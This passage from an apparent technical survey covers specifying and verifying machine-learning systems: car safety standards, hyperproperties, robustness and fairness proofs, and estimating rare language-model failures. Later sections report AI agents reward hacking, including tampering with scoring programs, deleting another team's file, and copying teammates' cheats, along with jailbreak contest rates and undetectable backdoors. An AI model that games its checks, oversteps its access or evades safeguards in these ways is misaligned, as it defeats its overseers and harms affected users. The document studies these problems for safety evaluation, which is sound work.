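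Events since the proposal have supported Dalrymple and colleagues' optimism about proofs more than their optimism about specifications. They expected AI to take over much of the work of verification, and the 123 verified libraries show that this has begun. But those proofs are mostly about crashes, which already had a definition.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the main public funder of the approach with £59 million, has also changed its plans. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems and extend its mathematical modelling tools instead, because general AI had advanced faster than expected (ARIA, 2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page,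 the goal is now to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the physical equipment they control.

### Safety standards for cars

Car makers have to decide what to require of a trained component even without a complete specification. Under their main safety standard, ISO 26262, engineers follow the traditional order of identifying hazards, setting safety goals, deriving requirements for each component, and checking the component against them. Salay and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that this process relies on a complete specification of each component's behaviour. Engineers can state "identify pedestrians" as a high-level requirement and trace it to a hazard, but they cannot refine it far enough to check every output. Some of the standard's rules for code, such as a ban on using one variable name for several purposes, have no meaning for a neural network.

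A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that cause danger without malfunctioning, for example because a sensor performs poorly in fog. It suits neural networks better, but according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published a supplement to both, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. According to its introduction, detailed requirements for acceptably safe AI are not possible, because the applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Each project must instead build an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that the focus moves from the implementation to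 the data and the development tools.

Engineers still derive requirements, but from more sources. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists sources including the definition of the input space and the weaknesses that appear once the system is in use. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a network that estimates a battery's charge, explains that engineers may also have to adjust the requirements if the AI system cannot meet them. The rest of the vehicle's safety design then has to change too. By contrast, a programmer who finds a buffer overflow fixes the code rather than relaxing the rule against it.

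In Burton's account, the formal property starts as a contract, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Burton considers it impossible to prove for realistic systems, so engineers require only that it hold with a minimum probability. The supplement doesn't specify that probability. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the supplement assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, but nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions.

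Language models widen the gap. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment (making a system act as people intend), and that its methods are incomplete for language models in vehicles. One of those methods is reward modelling, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of a language model's answers. These judgements, like the labelled photographs of pedestrians, are examples that replace a written requirement.

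## Properties that compare two or more runs

A program that writes to position 42 of a five-element array breaks a rule whatever it does in its other runs, but many of the rules people want for learned systems concern several runs at once. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan to someone who earns £40,000 and approves one for someone who earns £39,000. Either decision could be right on its own. But if the two applicants are identical in every other way, something is wrong, and only a comparison of the two runs shows it.

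Such rules partly make up for the lack of specifications described in the previous section. A bank that can't define which applicants deserve a loan can still require that a higher income never hurts an applicant's chances.

### Secrets in ordinary programs

Security researchers met this problem in ordinary programs. The function below calculates the fee that a shop sees on a payment. The shop also knows the amount, but the customer's bank balance should stay secret:

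```c
int fee(int amount, int balance) {
  if (balance > 10000)
    return amount / 50;     /* 2% */
  return amount / 100;      /* 1% */
}
```

If a shop can see a customer's fee but not their balance, the fee can still reveal something about the balance. For an amount of 500, the fee is 10 if the balance is 20,000 and 5 if it is 3,000, so the shop can tell which customers are rich. The rule against such leaks is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed in 1982. In its simplest form, it requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are.

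No property of single runs can express this. Suppose there were such a property P, a set of acceptable runs. A program that charges everyone 1% leaks nothing, and neither does one that charges everyone 2%, so P must contain all the runs of both. But every run of `fee` has the same inputs and output as a run of one of those two programs, so `fee` would satisfy P even though it leaks.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines properties of a program's whole set of runs. Let T be the set of all runs of a program. An ordinary property P is a set of runs, and the program satisfies it when T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and the program satisfies it when T ∈ H. Whether T belongs to H can depend on how the runs in T relate to each other.

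A k-safety property is a hyperproperty whose violation can always be shown with at most k runs. As in the 1985 definition of safety, finite beginnings of those runs are enough evidence, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1, and non-interference in the form above is a 2-safety property. For some hyperproperties, no k is large enough. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs. No number of slow runs is enough to show a violation, because enough fast runs could bring the mean back down.

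Removing some of a program's possible runs can break a hyperproperty, but it never breaks an ordinary property, because every remaining run is still acceptable. Suppose a program's design allows it to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If a programmer then makes it always output the secret bit, this only removes runs, yet the program now leaks the secret. Removing runs never breaks a k-safety property, because it cannot create a new group of runs that violates the rule.

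### A loan model with two applicants

Let x = (income, debt, gender) describe one applicant and x′ another. The network gives each applicant a score f(x), and class(x) is the resulting decision, approve or refuse. Each of the following formulas must hold for every possible pair x and x′.

Global robustness requires similar applicants to get the same decision:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

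Monotonicity in income requires that a higher income never lowers the score:

income ≤ income′ and debt = debt′ and gender = gender′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Individual fairness requires that gender makes no difference between applicants who are otherwise alike:

gender ≠ gender′ and |income − income′| ≤ ε and |debt − debt′| ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

When ε = 0, this last formula is non-interference, with gender as the secret input and the decision as the public output. A network that never receives the applicant's gender satisfies this property automatically but can still treat women differently through inputs that correlate with gender, such as occupation.

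In another common definition of "individual fairness", from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, the difference between two people's scores must be at most a constant times the distance between the people. Wurm points out that this is a form of global robustness. In the 2021 talk *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia separates both from group fairness, which concerns the probabilities of outcomes across a population.

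Local robustness looks like a comparison too, because every photograph near c must get the same class as c. But c is fixed. As Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, this means the right-hand side is already known. Somebody runs the network on c once, gets "stop sign", and writes that into the property:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = stop sign

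When c is fixed, a single run on a bad x shows a violation. Global robustness has no fixed c, so a counterexample must contain both inputs.

### Two copies side by side

The standard way to prove a two-run property is self-composition, which turns it into a one-run property of a larger system. Lamport and Schneider (2021) describe this method in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*. They run k copies of a system in parallel and treat the k current states as one combined state, so any k runs become a single run. This works directly for properties that constrain every group of k runs. Properties that also require another run to exist need a more elaborate version, which is the paper's main contribution.

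For a network, the combined system consists of two copies with the same weights, one for each applicant. Monotonicity then has the familiar form x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out. D_in contains the pairs of applicants who differ only in income, with the richer one second, and D_out contains the pairs of scores in which the second is at least as high as the first.

Verifiers often expect a box of inputs, and these pairs don't form one, because one income has to be at least as high as the other. Boetius and Leue solve this by building small networks by hand and attaching them before and after the two copies. The one in front takes any two incomes a and b and sends the smaller to one copy and the larger to the other. ReLUs can do this exactly, since

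max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

The network at the end subtracts the poorer applicant's score from the richer applicant's. An existing verifier can then treat the whole construction as one network with a box of inputs and an output that must never be negative.

Analysing the copies separately can make the proof fail, as it did for `buf[j - i]`. Suppose the score is f = ReLU(income − debt), with both inputs between 0 and 10. Interval analysis gives each copy's score the range [0, 10], so it can only bound the difference to [−10, 10]. Comparing the copies neuron by neuron works better, because the richer applicant's value of income − debt is at least as high as the poorer one's, and ReLU never decreases, so the richer applicant's score is at least as high too.

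The construction takes a lot of computation to verify. It doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of possible case combinations, from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. The set of inputs is also much larger, because a global property covers every possible applicant instead of a small box around one applicant.

### Every decision boundary breaks naive robustness

Global robustness as written above has a more basic flaw, which is that no useful classifier satisfies it. Suppose a network refuses applicant p and approves applicant q, and every point on the straight line between them is a possible applicant. Divide the line into steps no longer than ε:

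p = x₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ = q.

If every two neighbours had the same class, all the points from x₀ to xₙ would have the same class, and so would p and q. But p and q have different classes, so at least one pair of neighbours, at most ε apart, gets different decisions.

This argument applies to every classifier except one that gives every input the same answer. It holds for every ε above 0. It also holds for any connected set of inputs, because a chain of steps no longer than ε joins any two points of such a set, even where a straight line between them would leave it.

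Individual fairness has the same flaw if ε is above 0, because each step in the chain can also switch the gender. If ε = 0, the steps can't change any other attribute, so the property is satisfiable.

This applies to any classifier, however it was made. A hand-written rule that approves loans from £40,000 upwards treats £39,999.99 and £40,000 differently. The fault is in the specification, which forbids any boundary between decisions.

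### Abstaining and confidence thresholds

One fix adds an output that means "not robust here". Boetius and Leue express it as a rule that two close inputs must get the same class unless at least one of them gets the extra output. A bank's network could refuse applicants who earn less than £39,000, approve those who earn more than £41,000 and refer everyone in between to a member of staff. Every refused applicant would then earn more than £2,000 less than any approved one. A network that referred everybody would also satisfy the rule, so the bank would need a separate limit on referrals.

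Another repair limits how much the score can change between close inputs, rather than constraining their classes. Small changes in the score can then add up to a different decision over many steps.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, instead excuse pairs about which the network is unsure. If conf(x) is the highest probability that softmax gives any class, their version of global robustness is

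‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′).

The network may change its answer near a boundary, as long as its confidence there is at most κ. Replacing the distance condition gives a fairness version of this property.

To check such properties, they extended Marabou, the verifier from the vancomycin study, with two copies of the network and an approximation of softmax. Marabou handles only functions made of straight pieces. The researchers therefore calculate the winning class's probability from its lead over the runner-up, using a curve of 35 straight pieces. With two classes, the lead determines the probability exactly, so only the small error of the pieces remains. With n classes, ignoring all but the runner-up can add an error of up to

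(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²,

which is 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. The method is therefore limited to networks with two to five outputs. To remain sound, it proves the property for a threshold that is lower by the size of the error.

The experiments used networks of up to 50 neurons. One was trained on the German Credit data to classify bank customers as good or bad risks. The verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the network robust above 0.75, at distances up to 1.0. Three other networks predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 (the Adult data), whether a law student will pass the bar exam, and how likely a defendant is to reoffend (the COMPAS data). The verifier proved all three robust at thresholds above 0.5, taking 50 seconds or less for each proof.

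Some of these proofs may show very little. A network with two outputs always gives its predicted class a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts only exact ties. The property is then almost the same as the naive one, and the Adult and law-school networks are unlikely to satisfy it unless each gives the same answer for everyone, or at least for everyone in the same categories. This is plausible for Adult, because about 76% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting that for everyone would be almost as accurate as the network, which is right 77% of the time.

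The German Credit result has a similar problem. If each input runs from 0 to 1, as is common, any two customers are within a distance of 1.0. The result would then imply that if the network's confidence exceeded 0.75 for even one customer, it would give every customer the same answer. The counterexamples show that the network gives both answers, so its confidence would never exceed 0.75. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass this way, and they treat the match between confidence and accuracy as a separate problem.

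Counterexamples don't have this weakness, because anyone can check one by running the network twice. For the COMPAS network, the verifier found two defendants who differ in ethnicity but not in any other category, yet the network puts them in different risk classes. The network's confidence in one of the two answers was 0.969. The verifier took almost three hours to prove that no such pair exists at confidence above 0.999, and thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999 remain undecided. When the sensitive attribute was gender, the verifier found counterexamples at every threshold tried.

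### Testing groups of runs

Testing can handle larger models, since it only has to run them. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents Nomos, a language for writing k-safety properties. A Nomos specification has a precondition on the inputs, Python code that runs the model k times, and a postcondition that compares the outputs. For COMPAS, one specification takes a defendant from the data, makes a copy with 1 to 10 more felonies, and requires the copy's predicted risk to be no lower. This is metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the input changes in a known way, so nobody has to supply the right answer.

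The researchers wrote 30 properties for models of six kinds of data, ran 5,000 tests per property, and repeated the procedure ten times. They found violations of 24 properties, including every one about hotel reviews. One of these required that adding negative comments to a review not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The image model also violated a property, because it sometimes read a blurred digit correctly but misread the sharp original. Of the six properties without observed violations, four involved inputs that almost never affect the result, so the models satisfied them trivially.

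One property compares 20 runs in which a trained controller tries to land a simulated spacecraft. Ten runs start from one position and ten from an easier one where the ground is lower, with the same ten random seeds for each position. The controller must make at least as many successful landings from the easier position, but it sometimes made fewer. When some training episodes were restarted from the positions that had led to violations, the best resulting controllers had fewer violations than those from ordinary training in 8 of 10 comparisons, and the same number in the other two.

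These tests can't show that a property holds, and a violation is evidence of a fault only if the model should have that property. Christakis and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate model could still violate one of these properties. Whether such a violation matters depends on why the bank or court wanted the model to have the property.

### Building the property into the network

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) describes a way to guarantee two-run properties without verifying the main network, which can be of any complexity. The main network calculates a list of internal values from the input, and two much simpler models calculate a lower and an upper limit for each value. The system clips the values to these limits, and a linear layer turns the result into the output.

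Whatever the main network does, the linear layer receives only values between the limits, so a proof about the simple models and the linear layer covers the whole system. But the proof must hold for every value between the limits, including ones the main network never produces, so the method may restrict the system more than the property requires.

During training, a solver looks for a pair of inputs that could break the property, and the penalty for the violation grows while it persists. A final phase adjusts the limits and the linear layer until the solver proves that no such pair exists, which it did for every model in the experiments.

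In one experiment, networks had to recognise the digit zero in small images. The property required that changing every pixel by up to δ would move the network's score by at most ε. The answer depends on whether the score is above or below 0, so if the score is more than ε away from 0, no such change can flip the answer. Checking a new image takes one comparison because the proof already covers all pairs of images. SMiLE classified and checked the test images in 0.03 seconds. CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that calculates new bounds for each image, took 11.20 seconds.

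CROWN-IBP was more accurate, however. With δ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it classified 99.0% of images correctly with a guarantee, while SMiLE averaged 90.6%. Only about a tenth of the digits are zeros, so a model that always answered "not a zero" would score about 90%, with a guarantee for every image. SMiLE's average of 97.6% at δ = 0.01 was more convincing.

SMiLE did better on fairness, where the requirement was that changing a person's recorded race must not move the output by more than a set amount. CertiFair is a training method that encourages fairness but does not guarantee it. On three data sets, SMiLE was more accurate than CertiFair and generally at least as fair.

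### What makes these properties harder to verify

Complexity theory gives a surprising answer to how much harder it is to verify a property of two runs. In kind, it is no harder at all. Wurm's results for ReLU networks show that other features of a property matter more:

| Problem | Logical form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference, monotonicity, counterfactual fairness | For all x and x′ | co-NP-complete |
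| Finding a backdoor whose trigger uses a fixed list of values | There is a trigger such that, for all x | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Finding a bad output when the weights are uncertain | There are weights and an x | ∃ℝ-complete |

Finding a violation of an ordinary range property is NP-complete, so proving that the property holds is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but there may be no short proof that none exists. It is also co-NP-complete to prove non-interference, monotonicity or counterfactual fairness, which here means that switching a protected attribute never changes the decision. The complexity is the same because the two-copy construction only doubles the size of the network. Existing solvers can therefore check these properties, given a program that duplicates the network and links the inputs.

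Exact non-interference is often too strict. Even a PIN check violates it, because its answer has to depend on the secret PIN. Trained networks also violate it, but the dependence is less useful. According to Wurm, the secret will influence the output if it correlates with anything in the training data, though typically by far too little to matter.

Wurm therefore prefers to compare two populations, such as people with and without a protected attribute. For every input from one population, there must be an input from the other that produces nearly the same output. This "for every … there is" form probably makes verification harder, although Wurm has not proved this. SMiLE's fairness requirement relaxes the rule more simply, by allowing a small change in the output. It must still hold for all pairs, so it stays in co-NP by Wurm's general argument.

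A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network, usually through the training data. The network behaves normally unless an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixels, in which case it gives the attacker's chosen answer whatever else the image shows. With real-valued inputs, no finite number of runs can prove that a patch is a trigger, because the next image might get a different answer, which would prove that it isn't one. Freedom from backdoors is therefore not a k-safety property for any k.

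Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP and co-NP, which means that even someone who guesses the right trigger must still solve a co-NP-complete problem to confirm it. A patch of nine grey pixels with 256 shades each has about 5 × 10²¹ possible values. Wurm's result implies that, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false, checking a modest number of candidates with a robustness verifier cannot settle every case, however cleverly the candidates are chosen.

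Scanners for backdoors search heuristically instead. Some treat pixel values as continuous, which makes the search easier but allows it to return values that no real image can have. Wurm constructs a clean network in which such a search finds a "trigger" that uses a value halfway between the permitted ones. This may be one reason scanners report backdoors that nobody planted. Scanners can also miss real backdoors. Wurm cites a proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect.

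Uncertain weights make verification difficult for a different reason. Radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in the memory that holds the weights, and analogue chips store every weight slightly inaccurately. Verification must therefore check whether any weights within the tolerance, combined with any allowed input, produce a forbidden output. One run is enough to show a violation, but the term w × x, which is linear when w is fixed, is now a product of two unknowns, and further layers multiply in more.

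The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that are no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and is probably larger. Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ, even for networks without ReLUs, although such networks are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. The result holds even when the tolerances are very small. The proof requires the network to use some stored weights in two places, as image networks routinely do.

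Tool developers therefore can't simply add the weights as variables to their linear formulas. Interval arithmetic still gives valid bounds, because it can multiply ranges, but those bounds may be too loose to settle close cases. In practice, engineers protect the memory with error-correcting codes and redundant copies. Proofs about ordinary programs rely on similar protection. For example, a proof that an array index stays in range assumes that no stray particle changes the index after the check.

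## Errors that never happen and errors that rarely happen

A proof that an array index stays in range allows no exceptions. Developers usually can't prove that a pedestrian detector or a chatbot never makes an error, so they accept the component if its errors are rare enough. Burton's condition for cars, for example, requires acceptable outputs for a large enough share of the inputs that meet the stated assumptions, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. A requirement that errors be rare is different in kind from a safety property and needs different evidence.

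### Why a failure rate is not a safety property

Suppose r is a random whole number from 0 to 5:

```c
int a[5];
a[r] = 0;    /* out of bounds when r is 5 */
```

This program overflows the buffer in one run out of six. It would still violate memory safety if the chance were one in a billion, because a safety property must hold in every run, however improbable.

Suppose the rule is instead that the probability of an overflow is at most one in a thousand. This rule limits how often overflows occur, so no single run can violate it. A property in the 1985 sense is a set of acceptable runs, and no such set expresses this rule. If the set includes the runs that overflow, the program above satisfies the property despite overflowing far too often. Excluding those runs would rule out a program that overflows once in a million runs, which the new rule allows.

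It isn't a k-safety property either. A hundred overflows in a row would be strong evidence that the program exceeds the limit, but a program that meets the limit could produce them by extraordinarily bad luck. Even the full set of possible runs doesn't determine whether a program meets the limit, since two programs can have the same possible runs with different probabilities.

Demographic parity, a common definition of group fairness, is a requirement of this kind. For a bank's loan model it says

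P(approve | woman) = P(approve | man),

so the approval rate must be the same for both groups. Take a rule that approves everyone who earns at least £40,000. If 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women earn that much, the rule violates parity. In another town, where the figure is 40% for both, the same rule satisfies it, with the same answer for every possible applicant. No pair of decisions shows the violation, whereas two applicants are enough to refute individual fairness. Seshia and colleagues class fairness and average-case robustness as hyperproperties "of a probabilistic nature".

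### Safety as low risk

Some researchers define safety in terms of probability. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) use a definition from the engineering literature, in which safety means minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. A harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity for people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities.

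Under this definition, severity matters as well as frequency. An error that costs £100 and happens once in a thousand uses has an expected cost of 10p per use. One that costs £1 million and happens once in a million uses has an expected cost of £1, so the rarer error carries ten times the risk.

Training minimises a network's average error, but Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why an accurate network may still be unsafe. The error usually measures how far the network's answer is from the right one, regardless of how much harm the mistake does to people. The training examples may come from different circumstances than those in which the network is later used. Where examples are scarce, the network's answers depend more on its design than on any data. And a system that makes only a few decisions can do much worse than its long-run average.

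The acceptable level of risk is partly a social choice. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year from motor vehicles but only tens from commercial aircraft.

### What a series of clean tests shows

If a component fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

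(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With any larger p, a clean series would have been less than 5% likely.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
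| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At that volume, even one failure per million queries would mean thousands of failures daily.

Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes about 10 million samples to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate.

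The same arithmetic gives a cheap form of verification for networks that are too large for a proof. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, look for boxes of inputs on which a network gives a particular output. Decision trees propose the boxes. The method then runs the network on n random points from each box and keeps the box only if every point gives the right output, where

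n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

With probability at least 1 − δ, at least a fraction R of an accepted box has the property. For R = 0.999 and δ = 0.05, 2,995 points are enough, however many inputs or neurons the network has. By contrast, finding the exact set of inputs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

The remaining 0.1% of the box could still matter a great deal. A small colour image gives the network 3,072 inputs, so within a box of such images, a smaller box half as wide in every direction fills only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the volume. If the network were wrong throughout the smaller box, random sampling would practically never find an error, but a search that follows the network's gradients might find one in a few steps.

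Both calculations also assume that the tests come from the same distribution as the uses. A researcher can choose the uniform distribution for a box of inputs. Burton writes that nobody can perfectly characterise the real distribution for a car, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road.

### Why "never" is false of a language model

A classifier that picks the highest score gives the same answer to the same input every time (rounding aside), but a language model's output usually depends partly on chance. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random with those probabilities. Softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score, so every token with a finite score has a positive probability. The probability of a whole text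 is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so it is positive too. Every text that fits within the length limit, including the instructions for a bomb, is therefore possible after any prompt, and no amount of further training can reduce its probability to zero.

That result is weaker than it may seem. If a text has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the whole text has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. A system that gave ten billion answers a day would take more than 10⁴⁷ years, on average, to produce it once. The argument also depends on exact arithmetic and on sampling from the full vocabulary. In 32-bit floating point, a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero. Many programs also discard all but the most likely tokens before sampling, and a developer can set the probability of forbidden tokens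 to zero. But the program around the model performs these steps, and the trained network itself provides no such guarantee.

People seldom want to forbid just one exact text. A harmful answer can be worded in a great many ways, and the probabilities of those wordings add up. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safety training, to five models trained to refuse them. When each model gave its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 answers per request.

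### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute and still reveals little about failures that occur once in a million answers. Most recent methods deliberately make the failure more common, then correct their estimates for the increase.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate a model's failure rate. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal values, a technique called activation steering. They draw answers from the unsafe version and give each harmful answer x the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe one. The estimate of the original model's failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers drawn.

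Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version every second time. With 500 answers from the original, there is a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful. The unsafe version gives about 250 harmful answers. If it made all of them more likely by the same factor, 5,000, each has a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate is

250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 1/10,000.

In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

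The weak point is the assumption that all harmful answers become more likely together. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces one kind of harmful answer that the original does produce, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error won't show in the sample. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to control this while retraining the model to make the event more likely. They monitor how uneven the sample weights become, and keep the retrained model closer to the original when a few samples begin to dominate. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used for training.

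Efficient estimates can still be imprecise. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, on average 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates on larger models takes too much sampling.

Other methods leave the model unchanged. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause partway through generating the answers and shift the remaining computation to the partial answers that look most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal values. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt sampling methods from statistical physics. Yang and colleagues tried that approach on their own events and report that it found none with a probability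 below about 1 in 100,000.

When only the answers are visible, as with most commercial models, a researcher can vary the prompts instead. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those a very long one, and a tenth of those an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. They estimated the probability of excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models, with as few as 200 queries. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the results changed considerably with the choice of distribution. They advise against treating the results as estimates of how often such answers occur in real use.

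In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an existing model, removed the last answer, and had the next model write a new one. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and, after the release, in actual use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of cheating, which the researchers predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers and found in 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

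Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour at rates as low as about 0.003%. A behaviour just below that threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

### Rates depend on conditions

A specification might say that an AI agent must never cheat on a task. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents do so in the reward hacking test of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The test uses ordinary tasks, and an agent might cheat by, for example, tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The average cheating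 rate over the 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures are good evidence that the models differ, but they are less informative about how often an agent will cheat for a particular user. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%, and a user whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating much more often than 0.8% of the time.

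Errors cluster in this way, at least in arithmetic. Kim and colleagues gave language models school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers used such patterns to sample difficult problems more heavily, which reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of up to 156. Models that all scored above 99.9% differed in failure rate by a factor of up to 2.4. But even if a model's average failure rate is one in a thousand, someone who keeps asking about 2/7 does not face an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error each time.

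Agents can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rate measured on single agents would have been badly wrong for these teams, and multiplying it by the number of agents would not have corrected it.

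Recognising that an AI agent has cheated also takes judgement, whereas checking whether an index was out of range only requires comparing two numbers. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) detects cheating with a language model that reads the agent's records. Because the model may miss some cases, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

### What an attacker changes

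An attacker can choose inputs that rarely or never occur in ordinary use. If a program overflows for exactly one value of a 32-bit input, each random test has a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the overflow, but someone who has read the code and knows the value can trigger it on every attempt. The llama.cpp bug described earlier required a token two gigabytes long. No ordinary model file contains one, so the program probably never failed on ordinary files, but it was still open to attack.

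The same applies to language models, where the search is often easier because an attacker can keep rewording a request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The most resistant model's safeguards failed in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of breaking that model at least once, and a skilled attacker could improve those odds by learning from each failure.

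These contest figures are also rates, but they depend on the contestants' skill as much as on the models. A better attack next month would change them even if the model stayed the same. Eshra and colleagues point out that automated searches for failures show where a model fails, but not how likely the failure is in normal use. A proof over all inputs avoids the problem because it holds no matter who chooses the input.

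### Which standard to require

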